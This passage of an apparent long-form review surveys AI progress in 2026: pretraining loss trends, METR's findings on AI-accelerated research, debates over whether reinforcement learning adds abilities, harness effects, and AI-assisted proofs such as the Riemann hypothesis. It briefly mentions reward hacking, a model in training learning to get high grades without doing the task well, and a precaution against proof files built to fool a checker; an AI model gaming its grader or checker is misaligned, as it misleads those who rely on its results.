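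The loss fell unevenly. According to thezvi, GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

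Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees the record as confirming that pretraining never plateaued and had merely become boring next to reinforcement learning. That is only half right for OpenAI. People who thought in 2024 that its base models had stopped improving were nearly right, but they were wrong to infer that pretraining could bring no further gains.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

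The total fall in loss since GPT-4 is not very surprising. In the table above, the part of the loss that training can remove, L − E, halves with every hundredfold increase in computation. If the same pattern holds for OpenAI's code, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about seven times as much computation when the unavoidable loss E is 0.3, and about 80 times as much when E is 0.6. Pachocki says that nobody knows the true value of E.

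Better training methods could replace much of the additional computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how much more efficient training methods become each year, which range from about threefold to fourfold. At the lower rate, three years of progress would be equivalent to using 27 times as much computation. It is unclear why so much of the gain came in 2026.

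One answer is that OpenAI had a backlog of research and computing power to use. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied what it had learned in the meantime, and then trained successively larger models on computing power that was already available. A contributor to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, another LessWrong discussion, had expected the first gigawatt data centres to make a visible difference once companies finished them in 2026.

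OpenAI's explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

The timing also makes it unlikely that AI assistance started the acceleration. In early 2026 the typical OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August the company's research staff were running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. Those figures measure how long the agents ran, not what they achieved, but they suggest that automation became important only after the loss had begun to fall quickly.

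A METR experiment from July tested how well agents do this kind of research alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to shorten the training time of a small language model, which volunteers had already cut from 45 minutes to under two. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 found improvements of about 1%, Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the apparent gains of two older models were noise. People had needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1%. METR found that agents generally do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. However, volunteers had already found the easy improvements, and the models OpenAI used by November were considerably stronger.

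The graph could also be misleading. thezvi reports that Toby Ord suspects its shape is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed the program that splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some improvement in 2024, but it cannot have caused a fall two years later. A more serious possibility is that newer models trained on a larger share of code, so they would predict code better without improving as much at other things.

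Microsoft measured its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's sample, splitting the text the same way, and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This shows that a second company reached a similar level, but it is only a partial check because both companies may have been training on more code.

The record plots loss against time, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against the computation used in training, which would show whether OpenAI had simply used more computation or had found a way to reach a lower loss with the same amount.

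### What the loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve on 4 December. Pachocki had proposed that laboratories agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it measures a model before reinforcement learning and so misses everything that later training adds.

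His comparison of OpenAI's models, relayed in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, illustrates the point. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Log-perplexity of base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

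The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet showed a similar but smaller rise, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses.

In the table, GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, so the larger pretraining run did bring a gain. People were disappointed because reasoning models had gained more at the same time, and for less money.

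Kaplan adds that companies could easily manipulate the measure, and that a limit on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. Pachocki had conceded part of this, noting that chains of thought make models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.

The two measures also diverge in 2026, when OpenAI's loss departs sharply from its earlier trend but the main capability indices do not depart from theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation from METR's researchers, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas most benchmarks let it write thousands before it answers. A sevenfold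 speedup in loss improvement is therefore no reason to believe that intelligence, on any of the usual definitions, is growing seven times as fast.

Anthropic's loss curve supports the view that pretraining still has room to improve. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), it includes three unreleased models, and the one from November has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2. The runs need not be enormous. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases far less. Outside estimates for GPT-4, from 2023, are around 2 × 10^25. The best Claude models are much better than GPT-4, and a fivefold increase in computation cannot explain the difference.

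### Whether progress itself has sped up

In autumn 2026 METR used internal data and about 15 interviews to investigate how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025 the capability scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed most of the current acceleration, with significant uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

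Outsiders cannot check that last judgement because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the remaining evidence comes from interviews and surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helps them, and METR calls these hard to interpret.

dprkay (2026) redrew the public graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the scores also fit quite well with a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

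The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more fundamental objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Reinforcement learning seems at least as plausible an explanation as METR's for the start of Anthropic's acceleration, but it is less clear whether it explains why the faster pace has continued.

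The earlier speed-up is well documented. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration in three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception is a set of unusual programming problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such problems. A gain in general intelligence should raise scores on them too, so the exception deserves more attention than it has received.

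Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, concluded in October 2026 that its own work had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational effort. At the end of November, however, its chief technologist, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

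Both companies may be right about themselves. They use different indices, and Anthropic may have automated more of its research, or started from further behind in reinforcement learning. Naam doubts that either kind of index reflects ordinary work. He calculates that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's graph had implied.

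### Whether another breakthrough is needed

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research with much bigger computers. He did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform what models can do. He thought they mainly lacked the ability to generalise as well as people do, and that a system that learns like a person was five to 20 years away. His company, Safe Superintelligence, raised its money to look for a way to build such a system.

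Developments over the next year partly contradicted Sutskever's remark about scale. Models' abilities changed enormously, but evidence from Anthropic suggests that better methods contributed more than size. Sutskever could fairly reply that progress through better methods is what one would expect in an age of research. None of the published improvements amounts to the new principle of learning he had in mind, though the laboratories keep many of their methods secret.

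Demis Hassabis gives even odds that one or two big ideas are missing, without specifying whether they would concern the network or the way it learns. Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI to work on new architectures is also ambiguous. Many transformers now use two of his earlier inventions. In January 2017, a few months before the transformer paper, he and colleagues published a way to use only part of a very large network for each token, and in 2019 he found a way to make attention faster when a model generates text. If his next design is of the same kind, people could disagree about whether it is a new architecture or still a transformer.

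People often take the need for a new paradigm to mean that general intelligence is a long way off. Scott Alexander disputes the inference in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that language models will never be enough, and asks how long the next idea of the same importance would take. His estimate uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a number of years will probably last about as long again. If the current idea is y years old, the chance that nothing replaces it within another x years is

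P(no replacement) = y / (y + x)

The transformer is nine years old. Setting the probability to one half gives x = 9, so the median date for an equally important idea is nine years away. Setting it to three quarters gives x = 3, so there is a 25% chance that the idea arrives within three years. If the missing idea has to be as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median date is 16 years away and there is a 25% chance that the idea arrives within a little over five years.

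The formula also gives a 25% chance that the wait for an idea like the transformer will exceed 27 years, and a 25% chance that the wait for one like deep learning will exceed 48. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes a long wait, with nothing between the multi-layer network in 1967 and deep learning. In 1977 the formula would have given a median of ten more years, but the actual wait was 33. Because the formula uses only the age of the current idea, it gives the same forecast whether a field is about to make a discovery or is stuck.

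Alexander thinks Lindy's Law is too pessimistic, because far more people now work on AI and AI systems are beginning to help. Pachocki also thinks AI could speed up this work. Because models suddenly produced a stream of results in mathematics, he thinks they could do something similar in pretraining research as soon as 2027. But he acknowledges that this research relies more on experiments, which take time and computing power however good the ideas are. The small gains in METR's July test are another reason for caution, although the agents it tested are already out of date.

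Another objection is that a discovery takes time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander answers that companies spent most of that time building computing power, which a new method could use immediately. The spread of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards partly supports him. OpenAI showed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. But that method was applied to existing pretrained transformers. Companies would have to train a new architecture from scratch, on chips and software they have spent years adapting to attention.

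Alexander also expects that if scaling stalls, laboratories will try the alternatives they already have until one works, and progress will continue. Something like this has happened once, between 2023 and 2025, when OpenAI's loss hardly moved but reasoning models made overall progress faster. The other alternatives are much less developed. Hope, Google's network with several rates of learning, had 1.3 billion weights, and no one has published a version of LeCun's JEPA trained at the scale of a leading language model.

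## Reinforcement learning and automatic checkers

Much of the progress OpenAI's models made while their loss did not fall came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Sceptics don't count this as progress towards intelligence, for two reasons. Some say the training only brings out abilities the network already had from pretraining. Others credit the conventional software that checks the model's work and runs its code.

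### One training step

Suppose the question is how many eggs thirteen boxes of fourteen hold. The model writes four answers, each with its own chain of thought, and they end in 182, 172, 168 and 27. The checker compares them with the stored answer, 182. It gives the first a reward of 1 and the others 0. The training software then works out each answer's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than its group:

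A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each of the three wrong answers has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The software adjusts the weights to make the right answer's tokens more probable and the wrong answers' tokens less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

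This method, known as GRPO, is crude because it gives every token in a right answer the same credit, including tokens in pointless detours. In the interview from The Transcript Desk, Yann Dubois of OpenAI calls this a major hurdle for agents, which may take thousands of steps before it is clear whether they succeeded.

If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most often on the hardest problems, which are the ones a model would have to learn from to gain a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has an 85% chance of getting it wrong sixteen times in a row.

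### Whether the training adds abilities

Most of the dispute relies on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each sample has probability p of being right, then for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 samples (1 − 0.99^256). Pass@1 measures how often a model succeeds, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring whether it can succeed at all. Training can raise one and lower the other. For example, a model that solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time has an average pass@1 of 15.5% and an average pass@256 of 96%. If training raises the first problem's success rate to 90% and lowers the second's to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% and average pass@256 falls to 50%.

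*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this pattern in real models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on those and 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
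|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning did better with few tries, but the base model caught up and usually overtook it after tens or hundreds. Results were similar for models of up to 32 billion weights and for models trained on code and on problems with images. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) attributes the trained model's narrower range of solutions to the way reinforcement learning samples. Solutions that were already common come up often and get reinforced, while rare ones become rarer.

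A base model given 256 tries at a problem may get it right by guessing. Answers in the AIME, a math competition often used for these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest AIME successes and found at least one sound derivation in five of six clear cases. The coding results looked the same, and a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests by guessing.

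*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) breaks the gains down more finely by comparing 20 published models with the models they were trained from. On physics problems, at the length limit used in training, the average gain consisted of 1.7 percentage points from finishing within the limit more often, 2.6 from being right more often once finished, and only 0.3 from solving problems the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries. Yang also identified 26 decisive steps in a sample of answers where training had helped. The starting model had already written all 26 in other attempts, and 17 of them appeared even in wrong answers that failed to carry the step through.

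These starting models had already learned from the written reasoning of stronger models, so they may have had less left to learn. But *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small mathematics model that had no such training. Given up to 64 tries, the base model could solve all 29 school problems that reinforcement learning had appeared to teach it to solve.

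### Results on the other side

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2025 that much longer training, on more varied tasks, let a small model solve problems its base model never solved. But Yang's analysis of a later version found that its whole gain on physics came from finishing in time. The clearest counterexample is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which used families of programming tasks that the starting model never solved. Because the model's programs never passed every test, the researchers first rewarded it for each test passed. This raised the rate of full success to somewhere under 1%, which was enough for ordinary all-or-nothing rewards to start working. After a long plateau, the model suddenly found the key strategy, and it ended up solving nearly all the tasks.

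Cai and colleagues dealt with the all-wrong groups differently. In each of three rounds, they found the limit of what a model could solve in 256 tries, showed it worked solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and then ran reinforcement learning. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion weights, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. With their method, the models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed. The total number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the models must have failed 38 problems that the base models had solved, and some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance. The worked solutions also came from a teacher model, so the gains can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

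In *Ring-Zero* (2026), Tang, Cao and colleagues trained a model with a trillion weights and found that pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that the model first discovers new ways of reasoning and then sharpens them. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes the reverse order, with narrowing first and expansion after prolonged training. The order may well depend on the starting model and the problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a controlled study, found real gains at pass@128 only where pretraining had left room for them and the training tasks were at the edge of what the model could do.

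Tang and colleagues say the new abilities were dormant in the pretrained model, and that pretraining sets a rigid upper bound. It is hard to see what result could refute this, because softmax gives every token some probability, so a base model can in principle produce any text, including any proof. It is more useful to ask how improbable a solution was before training.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving small steps the model can already do, which then combine into longer chains. Suppose a task needs 30 steps, and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 4.5 million tries, so an experiment would count the task as unsolvable. If training raises each step to 95%, the model will succeed about once in five tries. It could already do each step some of the time, but before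 training it could not, in practice, do the whole task. Most of the evidence against this claim comes from short mathematics problems, which have few steps over which such gains can compound.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found that the training a model needs grows as a power of the number of steps in a chain of reasoning, and rises more steeply for richer kinds of logic. This increase is significant, but much slower than the exponential growth one would expect if the model had to find each complete chain by chance.

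The sceptical results are also weak evidence against the transformer. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its base at every k they tried. *MATH-Beyond* (2025), which tests models only on problems their base models fail, likewise attributes failures more to the search for solutions than to an inability to learn them. If the same network can learn the missing reasoning from examples, its architecture was not the obstacle.

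### What a harness adds

A checker is also useful after training. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 256 attempts will contain two or three right answers on average. A harness can use a checker to find one of them among the roughly 250 wrong answers, and has no reliable way to do so without it.

Harnesses also run the model's code and return the error messages, search the web or a set of files, control what stays in the context window, and divide work among several copies of a model. All of this affects test scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The model scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

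The size of the harness's effect varies widely. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on questions that require research and tool use. In one harness, a single model alternated between reasoning and acting. In another, it planned first and then carried out the plan. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. For Claude Opus 4.7, the choice of harness changed accuracy on the harder questions by up to 28 percentage points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results went against this.

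Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the harness around the same model made a much smaller difference to success, at most eight points, but up to a fortyfold difference to the tokens used per solved task. Each harness typically failed in its own way, whichever model it ran. For example, one tended to run out of turns, and another looped idly until time ran out. *BankerToolBench* (2026), on investment-banking work, similarly reports that the harness has a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time.

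An agent's score reflects both the model and its harness, and changing the harness can even change which model comes first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well the ranking of models in one harness predicts their ranking in another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results but only 0.15 on a web browsing test, though the second figure is very uncertain.

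### Marcus's case for symbols

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus takes Claude Code as proof that he was right to argue for combining neural networks with symbolic AI. Its leaked source code contains a 3,167-line file built around a large set of if-then rules, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting. He regards this as classical symbolic AI that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky would have recognised. Claude Code, he writes, "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He applies the same label to systems that call a code interpreter, since the interpreter follows explicit rules.

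Under such a broad definition, he is plainly right that the leading agents are neurosymbolic. It is harder to show that the symbolic parts explain why agents have improved. If they do, changing the harness should affect performance more than changing the network. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. These scores allow a rough comparison of the two effects.

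| What stayed the same | What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent harness with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | 49.0% | 73.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent to Agentless harness | 23.2% | 38.8% |

New networks raised scores by 24 points in each of the first two rows. A new harness raised the score of GPT-4o, an older model, by nearly 16 points, but Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6% in three quite different harnesses. The simplest of the three, mini-SWE-agent, came within a point of the best. ARC-AGI-3 scores also rose steeply within the minimal Standard harness. If hundreds of if-then rules were the main source of recent progress, models in such simple harnesses should have scored far below those in more complex ones.

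The usual reply to Marcus is that the network does the difficult part. It detects when a calculation is needed, writes the program, and uses any error message to try another approach. Interpreters have existed for decades, but networks have only recently learned to use them, largely through reinforcement learning. A person with a calculator is also a hybrid in Marcus's sense, but most people would say the person chooses what to calculate.

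Marcus could make a better argument from how these networks are trained. The checkers used to train them to reason are symbolic programs, and today's reasoning models would probably not exist without test suites and exact answer-matching. Symbolic software therefore deserves credit even for what the network later does alone. This supports his view that neural networks and symbolic programs belong together, but not the claim that the network has to be replaced. That claim is harder to defend given Marcus's praise for Claude Code, which contains a language model. He adds that hybrids are only a starting point, and that trustworthy systems will also need explicit knowledge, reasoning and world models.

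Dubois, at OpenAI, thinks a general-purpose harness will not last, because each new model makes it obsolete. But he also says that if OpenAI froze its models and perfected the harnesses, people would already feel the effect of general intelligence in every field.

### Work without a cheap checker

The two sides make different predictions about fields such as law or management, where nobody can write a short program that recognises a good answer. Marcus expects the recent methods to work best in mathematics and coding and to reach their limits in less formal problems. He predicted that Claude Mythos would complete under 20% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid online work, and perhaps under 10%. Dubois sees no reason specific to mathematics or code why the same methods would not work elsewhere. He expects law and medicine to take longer, partly because the people who build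 the models are programmers, who can spot bad code immediately but lack the expertise to judge a contract.

Developers already use checkers that go beyond exact matching. Tang and colleagues began with exact matching, but the answers to harder problems could take several valid forms, so they had a second language model compare each answer with a reference solution. When there is no reference solution, a person or a model can grade against a list of criteria or say which of two answers is better. The reward becomes less reliable with each step away from exact matching, and a model in training may learn to get high grades without doing the task well. *SARL* (2026) tries to avoid graders by rewarding the structure of the reasoning, but this avoids the problem only if well-structured reasoning is also correct.

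Some of what models learn by training with a checker carries over to other subjects. The models that Yang studied had all trained on competition mathematics. Where developers disclosed the mix, physics made up at most about 1% of the data, except in Nvidia's model, which also trained on science and engineering problems. In all 16 cases where the starting model had enough room to finish its answers, the trained model also got more physics problems right, by 3.2 percentage points on average. But these physics problems still each have one correct answer and contain all the information needed to find it.

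Dubois thinks skills transfer more readily than subjects do. A model that is good at mathematics competitions will probably be good at programming competitions, which demand the same kind of thinking. Neither kind of competition teaches it to notice that a request is ambiguous or to work out what information is missing, which consultants and lawyers spend much of their time doing. His interviewer says GPT-5.5 scored 88.5% on OpenAI's internal investment-banking modelling tasks but 51.1% on Office QA Pro, another test of office work. One would expect differences that large if progress follows particular skills.

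Agents get middling results on longer scientific work. *SciWorkBench* (2026) tests them on real scientific workflows, and the best average scores were about 54 in biology, 57 in physics and 68 in chemistry and materials science, with a different agent leading in each. These agents are useful outside competition problems but still some way from mastering the work. METR's November tests and Epoch AI's trial of ordinary work supported a similar conclusion.

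So far this is closer to what Marcus predicted than to what the most confident engineers have promised. But the difficulty comes from the reward, so it would also affect a different network trained the same way, including the agents that Silver wants to build without human data. It may get worse as models improve. Dubois says that models already outperform most people in some fields, which leaves fewer experts able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

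## What the mathematical results of 2026 show

Language models advanced furthest in mathematics in 2026, partly because a program can check a proof written in a formal language even if no expert has time to read it. In May OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. According to Understanding AI, this was the first fairly famous problem resolved by a language model. Exactly six months later Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Most sceptics accept these results but dispute what follows from them.

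### What Riemann proposed

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers grow. Near x, roughly one number in ln x is prime. If each number up to a million were prime by chance with that probability, there would be about 78,627 primes, and the real count is 78,498. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis as the claim that the difference always stays about as small as it would be if the primes really were random. One precise version, for n of at least 2,657, is

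|P(n) − li(n)| < √n · ln n / (8π)

where P(n) is the number of primes up to n and li(n) is the smooth estimate. At a million the formula allows a difference of about 550, and the actual difference is about 130.

Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input. Apart from some that are easy to locate, the function's zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1, and in 1859 he proposed that this real part is always exactly ½. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error in the estimate grows roughly like n^θ. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that all these zeros lie within 3/8 of the line at ½, so θ is at most 7/8. For n = 10^24, this limits the error to very roughly 10^21, while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10^12.

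### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

In an earlier attempt that summer, Anthropic asked an internal research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it but improved a lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof.

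The successful attempt took about six weeks. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the note in which Alpöge announced the result. The note's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI made an announcement about a method named after Sergei Stepanov, to 16 November.

In 1969 Stepanov found a new way to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis that concerns equations in finite number systems. He built a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution of the equation. For example, (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3, because both the polynomial and its derivative are zero there. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if each solution is a zero of multiplicity ten, there are at most ten solutions. This method is hard to carry over to the primes because whole numbers have no derivative,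 so it is unclear what a multiple zero would be.

Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry, and each lift does part of what multiplicity did for Stepanov. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that there were tens like it.

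Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a much simpler setting and found the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His description of them came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

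### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files instead of a readable paper. The code is roughly seven times as long as Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that people have written in Lean. A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative certified the result.

Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but people have to check that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The two organisations checked both. They ran the proof through several independent programs, including two that have been proved never to accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They also worked from an inert copy, in case the original files contained code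 designed to make the checker accept an invalid proof.

Alpöge had said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers and critics repeated the figure. On 23 November he said it had been a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports the correction but gives no true page count. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* later estimated under 1,300 pages for a shortened version, but this figure is also unreliable because it uses the ratio of pages to code from the joke.

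The amount of code is easier to establish. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewritten versions, one of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be readable and a short one of about 76,000. The short version has less than half a percent of the original's lines and proves the same theorems. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked it and found no errors. Rubinstein is also writing an account in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. It had reached 265 pages by 22 November and was still incomplete.

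### The human guide

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but objected that people were crediting the AI alone. As far as he could tell, no current system could have done it without Alpöge. Claude's failure in the summer supports him, as it is the closest thing to a test without the expert. The comparison is imperfect because Claude may have improved by the autumn and OpenAI had published related work in the meantime.

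OpenAI's October release is better evidence of what models can do with little steering. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solve or make progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reported that month, in *New Math from OpenAI*, that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

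According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. By the Xena Project's count, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. When Aaronson wrote in November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several results without one had failed. The model could evidently find correct arguments without producing a formal proof, but readers had less reason to trust those arguments.

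OpenAI's models produced a larger result soon afterwards, a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, on 18 October. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the proof and the models' formalization of it in Lean the following day. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, limits how sharply waves can focus when averaged over time. It implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room a needle needs to turn in all directions, and mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI credits the models, but how much its staff steered them is less clear than for the single-prompt results.

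The Navier–Stokes result is harder to credit to either people or machines. The prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always stays smooth or can break down in finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had found a breakdown in a fluid under a smooth outside force. Charles Fefferman's official statement of the problem allows such a force in a proof of breakdown. OpenAI formalized its results in Lean. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted the progress he had made with Alpöge, which built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A dispute over credit followed. In November, on the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution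 than OpenAI's.

Together, the October results refute the general claim that a model needs an expert beside it to solve an open problem, but not Marcus's narrower claim about the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus also says that if artificial general intelligence had arrived, nobody would have needed Alpöge. That is true if the term means a system that can do everything alone. But this is a demanding standard, since we consider mathematicians intelligent even though they routinely get decisive ideas from each other.

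### Whether a proof has to explain

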